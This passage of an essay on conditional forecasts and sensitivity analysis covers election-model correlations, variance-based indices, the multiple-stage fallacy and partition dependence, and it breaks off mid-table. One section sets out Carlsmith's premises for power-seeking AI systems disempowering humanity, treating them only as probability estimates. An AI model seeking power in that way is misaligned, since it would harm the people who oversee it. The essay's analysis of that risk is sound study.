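So the defence also needs something that helps a candidate in one state and hurts him in another. A candidate who took up liberal positions to win Washington might lose Mississippi. Polls that reach too many suburban voters could also err in opposite directions, because suburbs lean Democratic in some states and Republican in others. One reader pointed out that in 2016 Trump beat his polls by 9.9 points in Alaska and 5.5 in Mississippi, while Hillary Clinton beat hers by 1.8 points in New Jersey and 6.6 in Washington.

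Gelman accepted that polling errors could go in opposite directions in different states, as they had in 2016, when the national polls were nearly right. But a forecast also has to allow for errors in the national polls, which affect every state in the same direction. He also thought that voters had sorted themselves by the candidates' positions by late October, and that the remaining surprises, such as bad news about the economy or the pandemic, would tend to help or hurt Trump everywhere. I find this persuasive for the last days of a campaign, though negative correlations between states would be easier to defend a year earlier, when candidates can still change their positions.

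The election gave his view some support. Gelman and Morris (2020) found in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* that, on provisional counts, Biden did about two points better than Clinton had in nearly every state. Adding two points to her results would have predicted the outcome about as well as their analysis of the polls. If most changes are national, one would expect a shift this even. But Biden won both New Jersey and Washington, so we can't tell from the result what would have happened elsewhere if he had lost them.

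### The Economist's opposite problem

The Economist's election model had thin tails and high correlations between states. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman discuss a reader's discovery that Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of the model's 40,000 simulations and won the presidency in every one of those. The team thought he would certainly be the favourite after winning Ohio, which was more Republican than the country as a whole, but they were less comfortable with the lack of a single exception. With none in 13,789 runs, the model's true probability of Biden losing the presidency after winning Ohio could hardly be more than about 1 in 4,600.

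Biden could win Ohio and still lose the election if Pennsylvania rejected many postal ballots. The model couldn't produce this scenario, because it forecast how people intended to vote and assumed that officials would count every ballot. Its published probabilities were therefore conditional on a full count, and considering how Biden could win Ohio but lose the election makes that assumption easier to notice.

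Morris and colleagues considered giving the model fatter tails, but recommended putting them in an error that all states share. Adding them to each state separately would weaken the correlations between states in extreme outcomes and could recreate the New Jersey problem.

Past elections provided a better test of the model than the team's own sense of what was plausible. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* applied the model to 2008, 2012 and 2016. Nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside ranges that should have contained 95% of them, and three were so extreme that each should happen about once in 6,000 forecasts. Some errors favoured one party and some the other, so one bad year for the polls couldn't explain them all. Giving the model fatter tails improved the fit only a little.

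*Concerns with our Economist election forecast* reports that the choice of tails made little difference earlier in the campaign, when Biden's chance of winning was around 85%. It mattered much more by the end of October, when Biden was far ahead and a tied national vote was about three standard deviations from the forecast. A bell curve gives a 0.1% chance of a result at least that bad for Biden, while the fatter-tailed curve that the team had considered gives 2%. The full model would have changed by less than this.

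On the day after the election, *Post-election post* (2020) used the model's simulations to update the forecast after a surprise in Florida. Biden had about 48.2% of the two-party vote there, where the model had expected 51.7%. In the simulations where his Florida share was within half a point of 48.2%, his chance of winning the presidency was 78%, down from 97%. The calculation uses his vote share because supposing only that he lost Florida would ignore the margin. *Digging into election models* had found that the margin mattered, and that losing Florida by itself would barely change his chances.

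The same runs gave Biden a 27% chance in Arizona and 30% in Georgia, and he won both. This may mean the model tied Florida too closely to the other states, but the evidence is weak because the two results are related and each had a fair chance of happening anyway.

### Sampling error and the critic's own beliefs

Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of FiveThirtyEight's simulations, or roughly 400 runs. His chances in Pennsylvania and Alaska within those runs have a margin of error of about five points, so the fall from 80% to 58% in Alaska is much too large to be sampling error. This is true even though anyone who searches all 1,225 pairs of states will find a few odd results.

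The margin of error grows quickly as the condition gets rarer. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 0.2% chance of winning California, so conditioning on that win would leave only 80 runs and a margin of up to 11 points. An event with one chance in 10,000 would leave four runs, too few for a useful estimate. A critic can then run more simulations or choose a more likely condition, such as Trump winning at least 45% of the vote in New Jersey.

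Whether a conditional forecast seems implausible depends on what the critic already believes, so more simulations won't settle the question. In his complaint about Pennsylvania, Gelman assumes that a Trump win in New Jersey would be part of a national landslide, which someone who expects local upsets would dispute. Such judgements are also easier to make about other people's models. In 2024, when Silver no longer ran FiveThirtyEight, he criticised its new model for a range in Pennsylvania from Biden winning by 18 points to Trump winning by 17. *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) points out that critics had said much the same about his own model.

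The modeller can judge better than the critic whether a dependence is a mistake. Before looking at the runs, she can write down the chance she would give Trump of winning Alaska if he wins New Jersey. If she wrote 90% and the runs give 58%, the model contains a dependence she didn't intend. If she wrote 58% and can explain why, she and the critic disagree. Gelman guessed that Silver didn't believe the Alaska figure, but we can't check this without a prediction from Silver.

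Trump won New Jersey in so few runs that changing what happened in all of them could move his overall chance by only about one percentage point, so a bad answer about New Jersey doesn't show that the overall forecast is wrong. The error matters to that forecast only if its cause also affects the other 99% of the runs. The correlation between Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, two states that mattered far more to the outcome, was believable.

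Real results are of limited use for judging how a model links the states. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, discuss how hard it is to check whether election forecasts are well calibrated. One difficulty is that the 50 state results are related, so they can't be treated as 50 separate tests. A comment on *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* proposes scoring the states one after another, using each state's probability given the results already counted. If the candidate in the opening example won both X and Y, the first forecaster's probabilities would be 10% and 10%, and the second's 10% and 80%. Scoring the states separately would rate the two forecasters as equally good. Scoring them in sequence still tests only the combination of results that occurred.

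Conditioning also selects only from runs the model has already produced, so it can't show how the forecast would respond to different inputs. The Economist's team worried that their model might fix the states' relative positions in advance and ignore the state polls. To check, they added four points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll and ran the model again. His forecast there rose by about three points, which reassured them that the polls were having an effect.

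## Sensitivity analysis as conditioning on an assumption

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's result depends on its inputs. The Economist's team did a small one when they added four points to Biden's Pennsylvania polls and reran their model. As in conditional forecasting, the analyst supposes something and sees what happens to the result. But she may suppose something that nobody will ever observe, and the methods differ in how they treat the model's other inputs while she changes one.

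### An event, a parameter or a choice of model

Suppose a model forecasts when the bridge will open, and one of its inputs is whether parliament approves the full budget this year. This is an event, so the forecaster will eventually know which of her two conditional forecasts applies.

Another input might be the average speed at which crews can build in soft ground. This is a parameter, a quantity that the model treats as having a true value. Conditioning on a speed of ten metres a week means supposing that this is the true value and letting the weather, the vote and the other inputs vary as before. The finished bridge will make some speeds more plausible than others, but nobody will ever learn the true speed for certain, so nobody can score a forecast that assumes it.

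The modeller must also choose a curve that relates the work done to the time elapsed. It could be a straight line, or it could start slowly, speed up and slow down again. Real construction will follow neither curve exactly, so this structural choice has no true value in the ordinary sense. Conditioning on it means running the whole model with each curve in turn. To average the two results, she has to weight each curve by her confidence that it is the better approximation. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, treat alternative rules as the possible values of one more input, so that the usual methods apply. They don't vary a model's basic principles, since that would produce a different model, but they admit that principles and assumptions are sometimes hard to tell apart.

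Some inputs are conventions, such as the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost or benefit counts than a present one. UCSF's *Decision and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a set of course notes, classes the choice of discount rate as methodological uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about a true value, such as how well a treatment works. No evidence about patients could show that 3% is correct and 8% is wrong, so a 50% probability on each would not describe anybody's uncertainty. It is clearer to report the result at each rate.

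### Changing one input from a baseline

In the simplest method, the modeller starts from a baseline, usually her best guess for every input. She sets one input to a low value and then a high one, records each result, and resets the input before moving to the next. Dividing the change in the result by the change in the input gives a slope, which she can use to compare how much the same change in an input affects the result at different baselines.

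A tornado chart has a horizontal bar for each input, running from the result at the input's low value to the result at its high value. The bars are sorted from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. *Cost-effectiveness of MLC601 in post-stroke functional recovery compared with placebo* uses one to assess a medicine for people recovering from strokes. The medicine remained cost-effective at both extremes of every input, so no single input could overturn the conclusion within its assumed range, but two inputs together might. The study also ran 10,000 random simulations, and the medicine was cost-effective in at least 95% of them across a range of limits on what a health system would pay for the benefit.

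The same method works on data. Suppose a forecast of a new bridge's delay is the average delay of five similar bridges, which opened 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 months late. That average is 6 months. Leaving out the last bridge lowers it to 3 months, while leaving out any other raises it to at most 7, so the forecast depends mostly on the last bridge. Leaving that bridge out means assuming that its delay has no bearing on the new one, perhaps because a war interrupted its construction. Judging whether that assumption is reasonable requires knowing more about the bridge than how late it opened.

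Leaving out one point at a time can also miss the influence of points that support each other. If two bridges had opened 18 months late, a planner who prepares for the longest delay on record would see no change after leaving out either one. Leaving out both would reduce the longest delay to 4 months.

### Variance-based indices

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary together. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. If Y is the model's result and X is one of its uncertain inputs, the first-order index of X is

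S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average of the result Y for a given value of X, with the other inputs free to vary. The sensitivity index for X is the variance of these averages across the values of X, divided by the total variance of Y. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the index as the expected fractional reduction in the variance of Y if X could be fixed. They also note that Karl Pearson proposed the same ratio in 1905. Its modern name, the Sobol' index, comes from a 1993 paper by Ilya Sobol'.

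The averages in the numerator are conditional forecasts. Suppose Y is the model's probability for the target question and X is a yes-or-no condition. Then E[Y|X] equals p1 with probability q and p0 with probability 1 − q, so

Var(E[Y|X]) = q·(1 − q)·(p1 − p0)²

This is the squared gap, weighted by how uncertain the condition is, which also appeared in the approximation for value of information.

The total index measures what would remain uncertain if the analyst knew every input except X:

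T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

For independent inputs, the total index equals the first-order index plus the index of every interaction that involves X. An interaction is the part of the effect of changing inputs together that doesn't come from changing each one separately.

### Two assumptions that matter only together

Suppose a model forecasts whether regulators will approve a new vaccine by 2032. Assumption A is that a funder pays for a large trial, and assumption B is that the vaccine's protection lasts at least a year. The two are independent, and each has a 50% chance of holding. The probability of approval, U, is 0.6 if both hold and 0.1 otherwise.

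| | B holds | B fails | Average over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| A fails | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The conditional forecast is 0.35 if A holds and 0.10 if it doesn't, because conditioning on A leaves B at its 50% chance. An analyst whose baseline is that neither assumption holds might still conclude that neither matters, because changing A or B alone leaves her forecast at 0.10 and both bars in her tornado chart have zero length.

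The results of one-at-a-time analysis depend entirely on where she starts:

| Baseline | Effect of changing A | Effect of changing B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A holds | 0 | +0.50 |
| Only B holds | +0.50 | 0 |
| Both hold | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A and B play identical roles in the model, but if only A holds at the baseline, B appears all-important and A appears irrelevant.

The model's result is 0.6 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5² = 0.0469. The conditional averages for A are 0.35 and 0.10, each with probability one half, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25² = 0.0156. Dividing the second variance by the first gives A a first-order index of one third, and B has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between A and B. It counts towards both total indices, so each is two thirds and their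 sum is more than 1.

The total index for A can also be calculated directly. If B holds, the forecast is either 0.6 or 0.1 depending on A, which gives a variance of 0.0625. If B fails, A has no effect, so the variance is zero. The average variance is 0.03125, or two thirds of the overall variance.

These are shares of the variation in the model's probability. Most of the uncertainty about approval itself would remain even if both A and B were known. The overall forecast is 0.225, so the event, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174. Knowing both A and B would remove only 27% of that, and knowing A alone would remove 9%. Anyone who reports that A "explains a third of the variance" should specify which variance they mean.

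Conditional averages can also miss an assumption's effect. Suppose the vaccine had a 0.6 chance if exactly one of A and B held and 0.1 otherwise. The forecast would be 0.35 whether or not A held, so the gap and the first-order index would both be zero, although A would always change the result by 0.5 once B was settled. The total index would be 1, which reveals the effect. A forecaster who has only p1 and p0 can look for such cases by asking whether some other event would reverse the effect of the condition.

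### How the assumed range sets the ranking

Suppose two inputs have equal slopes and their effects add up. If their ranges are equal, their bars have the same length and each input accounts for half of the variance. Doubling the range of one input, without changing the model, doubles its bar and quadruples the variance it contributes, so it now accounts for 80% of the total.

Analysts often have to choose ranges with little evidence. *Cost-utility of aripiprazole once-monthly versus paliperidone palmitate once-monthly injectable for schizophrenia* varied 45 inputs one at a time, using published 95% confidence intervals where they existed and ±10% of the baseline where they didn't. A fixed ±10% doesn't reflect how well an input is known, so a poorly measured input could get a narrower range than a well-measured one, and a lower place in the chart.

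For a yes-or-no assumption, the probability assigned to it has the same role as the range of a numerical input. If the probability of a funder (A) in the vaccine example rises from 50% to 95%, the forecast is still 0.35 with a funder and 0.10 without one. But the first-order index of A falls from 33% to about 5%, while that of B rises to about 90%. A's low index should not much reassure someone who thinks the modeller is overconfident about the funder, because the index is calculated using the modeller's probability.

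Modellers can also choose ranges that give the answer they want. Saltelli and colleagues warn that an honest analysis may show an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts modellers to adjust the uncertainty in the inputs. They write that in disputes over regulation, the regulated side tends to exaggerate uncertainty and regulators tend to understate it.

### Assumptions that nobody varies

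An assumption that stays fixed has an index of zero by construction, and the analyst divides the variance among the inputs she varied. In the vaccine example, A accounts for all the variation in the result if she fixes B as true, and the result does not vary if she fixes B as false.

Structural choices are easy to leave out in this way, since they have no obvious range. Borgonovo and colleagues tested the Garbage Can Model, a simulation of an organisation in which people, problems, solutions and occasions for making decisions move around a grid and meet by chance. They varied seven numerical parameters and three rules about rank, and ran all 11,664 combinations. On average, only 10.3% of decisions solved a problem. The rule for whether a problem's rank limited the occasions on which people could consider it affected this share more than any other input, and varying the parameters alone would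 not have revealed its effect.

The ranges matter here too, as Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge. They switched each rule between hierarchy and no hierarchy, but varied the participants' maximum ability only between 8 and 10. The result shows that a conventional analysis can miss a rule that matters a great deal, but with such different ranges it doesn't show that rules generally matter more than numbers.

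### When the inputs are correlated

In the vaccine example, funders would probably look at early laboratory results before paying for a trial, so A and B would tend to hold or fail together. If each still has a 50% chance of holding, but they hold or fail together 80% of the time, the forecast given A rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, because A is now evidence for B.

| | Independent | Agree 80% of the time | Always agree |
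|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Total index of each | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley effect of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With correlated inputs, the indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares. The first-order indices can add up to more than 1, and an input's total index can be smaller than its first-order index. In the last column, learning A determines the model's result, but A adds no information for someone who already knows B.

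*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) discusses a remedy from game theory. An input's Shapley effect is the additional share of the output's variance explained by learning that input, averaged over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs. For A and B, it is the average of the first-order and total indices, which is one half in all three columns. Shapley effects can't be negative and always add up to 1, which makes them convenient for ranking. However, two inputs that determine each other exactly get the same Shapley effect, even if the model uses only one of them. This is because the Shapley effect reflects both an input's effect in the model and the information it gives about other inputs, just as p1 reflects both an event's effects and what the event is evidence of.

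One-at-a-time analysis has a different problem when inputs are correlated, because changing A while holding B fixed may produce combinations that hardly ever occur. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, say that conventional tornado diagrams give biased results in this situation. That is true if the aim is a forecast given A. Holding B fixed is still the right way to estimate the effect of A alone, provided the model describes causes correctly and A does not influence B.

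### The case against one-at-a-time analysis, and for it

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use a geometric argument to criticise varying one input at a time. They treat each combination of inputs as a point in a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to its limit reaches the middle of a face, but never a corner, so every point the method can reach lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25%, and the rest is unexplored. Saltelli has called this "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when its inputs move freely.

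This overstates the problem for simple models. If the effects of ten inputs add up, moving each input separately reveals everything about the model, however much of the cube stays empty. The empty corners matter when inputs interact, as A and B do. But an analyst who has moved only one input at a time cannot tell whether the inputs interact.

Saltelli and colleagues also reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, 41% varied inputs together, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear method. Only 7% of the papers used clearly linear models, in which each input always has the same effect. The review shows that the weak one-at-a-time method is common, even in influential papers. Despite what its title suggests, it doesn't show how many conclusions were false, because the reviewers classified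 the methods without redoing the analyses.

The main argument for one-at-a-time analysis is that it is easy to follow. If only one input changed, the change in the result must have come from that input, and a reader can check this by repeating two runs. A sensitivity index of one third is harder to explain, and it doesn't show whether the result rose steadily or jumped at some threshold. McCabe, Paulden and colleagues (2019), in *One-Way Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, observe that health economists still use the method because decision makers want to know how changing a particular input would affect the result.

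Their proposal answers the same question with a different calculation. As Gal and Benedict describe it in *A Computationally Efficient Alternative Method for Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, the analyst fixes one input at several points of its distribution, lets all the others vary at random, and reports the average result at each point. These averages are the E[Y|X] of the first-order index, and a reader can plot them as a curve. The drawback is the number of runs. With 45 inputs, nine points per input and 1,000 random trials per point, the method takes 405,000, compared with 91 for a tornado chart.

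A rough version needs no extra runs if the modeller has already run random simulations. She can sort the runs by the value of one input and average the results within each group, much as Gelman sorted FiveThirtyEight's runs by who won New Jersey. Saltelli and colleagues found that papers in medicine and economics often ran such simulations and then published a tornado chart from separate runs, without using the simulations to rank the inputs. The chart is still useful because it is clear. Redrawing it from a second baseline, or varying the two or three most uncertain inputs together, would show many of the interactions it misses.

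### Interpreting a large dependence

The optimist and the pessimist about the bridge were 30 points apart only because they disagreed about the budget vote. In a model with many inputs, a sensitivity analysis can show which input such a disagreement is about and how much it changes the forecast. But the analysis provides no evidence about the input itself, so it gives neither person a reason to change their view of it.

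A forecast can depend heavily on one input and still be reliable. Forecasts of solar eclipses depend heavily on the Moon's orbit, which astronomers know very precisely. When an important input is poorly known, STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* recommends getting better data for it or, failing that, being open about the uncertainty in both the input and the result. A forecaster who does neither may be overconfident, even if her central estimate turns out to be right.

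A dependence sometimes counts against a model. If the result changes sharply with an input that should be irrelevant, the modeller may have found an unexpected feature of the world or a mistake in the code. It can be just as suspicious if the result doesn't change with an input that should matter. Both objections rest on separate knowledge of how the result should respond. Someone who rejects a forecast because it depends on an assumption should therefore say which other value she finds more plausible, and why. The modeller can then use the model to see how far the forecast would move.

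## Forecasts built from several conditions, and scenarios

A sensitivity analysis starts from a finished model and varies its inputs. Forecasters who have no model often build a forecast by hand, by listing the steps that must all succeed before an event can happen and multiplying their probabilities. The correct way to multiply them is the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

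Each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose a start-up will launch a satellite this year if and only if a regulator grants it a licence and an investor pays for the rocket. A forecaster gives the licence a 20% chance. She thinks the investor is 90% likely to pay if the start-up gets the licence, and 15% likely if it doesn't. The chance of a launch is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the overall chance that the investor pays is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

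When a step is necessary, p0 is zero, so the law of total probability becomes p = q·p1. The forecast given that the step happens is therefore the overall forecast divided by the step's probability. News of the licence would raise the forecast to 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%, and news of the payment would raise it to 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%. The least likely step is the pivotal one, because its success raises the forecast most. The expected size of the revision for a necessary step is 2·(1 − q)·p, so it is also largest for the least likely step.

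The q in this division is the step's overall probability, whereas the chain rule uses its probability given the earlier steps. Dividing 0.18 by the investor's factor of 0.9 gives 20%, the chance of a launch if someone guaranteed the payment in advance. That is much lower than 60% because an actual payment would be evidence that the licence is on its way, and a guarantee is not. The order of the steps also changes the factors, though not their product. If the forecaster had started with the investor, her factors would have been 0.30 and 0.60, and the investor would have looked like the harder step.

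### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the chain rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest set a high bar, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this transformative AGI, set the price limit at $25 an hour, and think it requires ten steps.

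| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Total if this step were assured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs (inference) below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.67% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 0.87% |
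| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.42% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.40%, and the last column divides that product by each of them. If AGI were sure to become cheap enough to run, the product would rise to 2.5%. Ruling out a derailing war would raise it only to 0.57%, and ruling out all five kinds of derailment would raise it to 1.1%.

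These totals apply when a step is assured, as with the investor's guarantee. Learning that a step had succeeded would have a different effect, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think some steps are more or less likely in a world on track for transformative AGI than they are overall. They expect a higher risk of war in such a world, so their overall chance of avoiding a derailing war must be above 70%, and news that no such war was coming would leave the total below 0.57%. They think very cheap chips are substantially less likely overall than in such a world, so news that running costs had fallen far enough would probably take the total above 2.5%.

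The running-cost step drew the sharpest criticism. It requires software and hardware together to improve at least 100,000-fold on the current cost of computation or on the brain's efficiency. In a long comment on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic argued that the paper greatly overestimates how much computing the brain's work would take. The critic calculated that, by the paper's figures, replicating human vision should need millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, and said that AI already matched people on a range of perceptual tasks. A co-author replied that they did not believe AI had to simulate neurons precisely. But even if the critic persuaded them to raise this step's probability to 50%, the overall probability would be only 1.2%. Someone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is likely must also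 reject the paper's estimates for several other steps.

### The ten steps since 2023

These numbers date from June 2023, and most of them can't be checked yet. The hourly cost of an AI that does nearly all human work, for example, can't be measured before such an AI exists, but there is evidence on some related quantities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, report that training runs for the leading models cost between $100 million and $1 billion and that investment in larger ones continues. This is encouraging for the step about chips and power. They also cite METR's December 2025 estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. That is progress towards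 the first step, but it doesn't show that the algorithms can learn nearly any job.

Each of the five steps about derailment can fail at any time before 2043 but can't be confirmed until then. By February 2026 none of the five dangers had halted development. Four companies released major models within 25 days at the end of 2025, and two of them released new ones on 5 February. Nearly three years without a derailment are weak evidence about the next seventeen. If the risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three raises the chance of avoiding one from 70% to 74%. The same adjustment to all five steps raises the overall probability from 0.40% to 0.46%.

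### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky has described how such a product can be far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's first complaint, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is that people multiply the overall probability of each step instead of its probability given that the earlier ones happened. His example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged whether Trump would collect enough delegates from March to June, he pictured the weak candidate he already had in mind, when he should have pictured one who had just won his way through to March.

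The effect can be large. Suppose a project has three steps, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the three overall chances gives 12.5%, but the true chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. Each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so the correct factors are 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89. A forecaster who knows this may still raise the later factors too little, much as the students in the election experiment barely changed their forecasts when they only supposed a result.

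A deadline also links the steps. The co-author who replied on the forum pointed out that if AGI algorithms arrived as late as 2038, little time would remain to train them on real-world tasks. If they arrived in 2028, the second step would be much easier. The 40% has to be an average over all possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each is if the first step succeeds.

Another source of error is a reluctance to give high probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75% in late March, this must have meant something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. Without a market price as support, a forecaster who gave that 90% might have sounded overconfident. The error from such caution compounds over many steps. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success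 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%, but a forecaster who gives each step 85% will estimate about 20%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that a total above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. But ten factors of 80% each would give about 11%, and 80% isn't obviously unreasonable for a step that assumes all the earlier ones succeeded. Their own total, about 0.4%, is equivalent to ten factors of about 58% each.

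Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also leaves out any way of reaching the outcome without one of them. The critic on the forum compared the 2043 estimate to a mistake about the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The mistake is to assume that the sum can be above average only if all five quantities are, which gives a chance of one in 32. For quantities with bell-shaped distributions, the chance is actually one half, because a large surplus in one can make up for shortfalls in the others. In the same way, unexpectedly good software could make up for disappointing chips.

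The co-author replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, but that doesn't answer the objection. One in 32 is the correct probability that all five quantities are above average, but the mistake is requiring all five to be. A better defence is that the paper's steps are broad enough to cover many routes. For example, the running-cost step counts software and hardware gains together. The critic later conceded that this part of the complaint was unfair, because the paper does consider AI far more efficient than the brain.

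Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also write that their total is much lower than they would otherwise have guessed. Like the bridge forecaster's numbers, their overall guess and their estimates for the parts were inconsistent, and they chose to trust the parts. Someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy could reasonably choose a figure between their total and that guess.

### Why a single overall guess is no safer

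A forecaster who gives up on listing steps still depends on them, but she no longer sees which ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this point about his own estimate of the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He breaks it into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
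| Building powerful AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

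Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%, or 13% if either of the 40% premises is assumed to be true. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He lists the same three dangers as Yudkowsky and accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. But he argues that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some events do need many things to go a certain way. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance about the number of steps because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of six. With low and high values for the premises, his answer ranged from 1% to 40%.

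When a forecast isn't broken into separate conditions, readers can't always tell what it assumes. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the respondents were probably imagining different obstacles in the two cases, but the dates alone don't show which.

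*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that splitting an event into alternative routes can cause the opposite error. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance when the right figure is 2%, she will put the event at 65% instead of 18%. One way to catch both errors is to estimate the probability that the event happens from the steps it needs, estimate the probability that it doesn't from the ways it could fail, and check whether the two add up to 100%. If the total is far from 100%, at least one of the lists needs more work.

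### Why detailed scenarios feel likely

A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, is a set of conditions told as a story, so the chain rule applies to it too. If a story has ten details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11% chance of being right.

Readers seldom notice this, because detail makes a story more convincing. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A second detail may supply a motive or make the first easier to picture, but it can only reduce the number of futures that fit the description.

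A vivid story can also make people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency, in which he is removed from office and Kamala Harris becomes president. She could also have become president by winning an election, so her becoming president through his removal could not be more likely than her becoming president at all.

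The conjunction fallacy leads people to overestimate the probability of a chain of events, while the multiple-stage fallacy leads them to underestimate it. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy may be more prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. Readers tend to overestimate the probability of ten steps told as a story, but underestimate it if the same steps are listed in a table, each with its own cautious percentage.

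### How the list of categories changes the answer

Planners often write three or four scenarios and ask experts for the probability of each, but the choice of scenarios affects the answers. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people lean towards assigning equal probabilities to all the listed events. They call this partition dependence, and suggest that it arises because people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

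A simple formula captures the idea. If an event covers k of the n categories on the list,

stated probability = w · belief + (1 − w) · k/n

where w is the weight people put on what they know. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of AGI before 2035, and w is 0.7.

| Categories offered | Stated chance of AGI before 2035 |
|---|---|
| Before 2035; later or never | 29% |
| Before 2035; four categories for later or never | 20% |
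| Four periods before 2035; later or never | 38% |

The value of w is invented, but it shows how a questionnaire could nearly double a forecast without changing anyone's beliefs. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work on the same bias, found support for it, but the effect depended more on context than expected.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model to look for ways to reduce the bias. One approach that follows from the formula is to ask separate yes-or-no questions and subtract the answers. If the forecaster gives her probability of AGI before 2035 and then before 2045, both answers contain the same unwanted 0.15, which the subtraction cancels. The resulting probability for the decade in between will still be too small by the factor w, but it won't depend on how many other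 periods the questionnaire lists.

### Averaging forecasts across scenarios

To get an overall forecast from several scenarios, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each scenario by her forecast within it and adds the results. This is the law of total probability with more than two branches. Suppose the target question is whether AI will be able to do most remote office work by 2035.

| Scenario | Probability | Forecast in this scenario | Contribution |
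|---|---|---|---|
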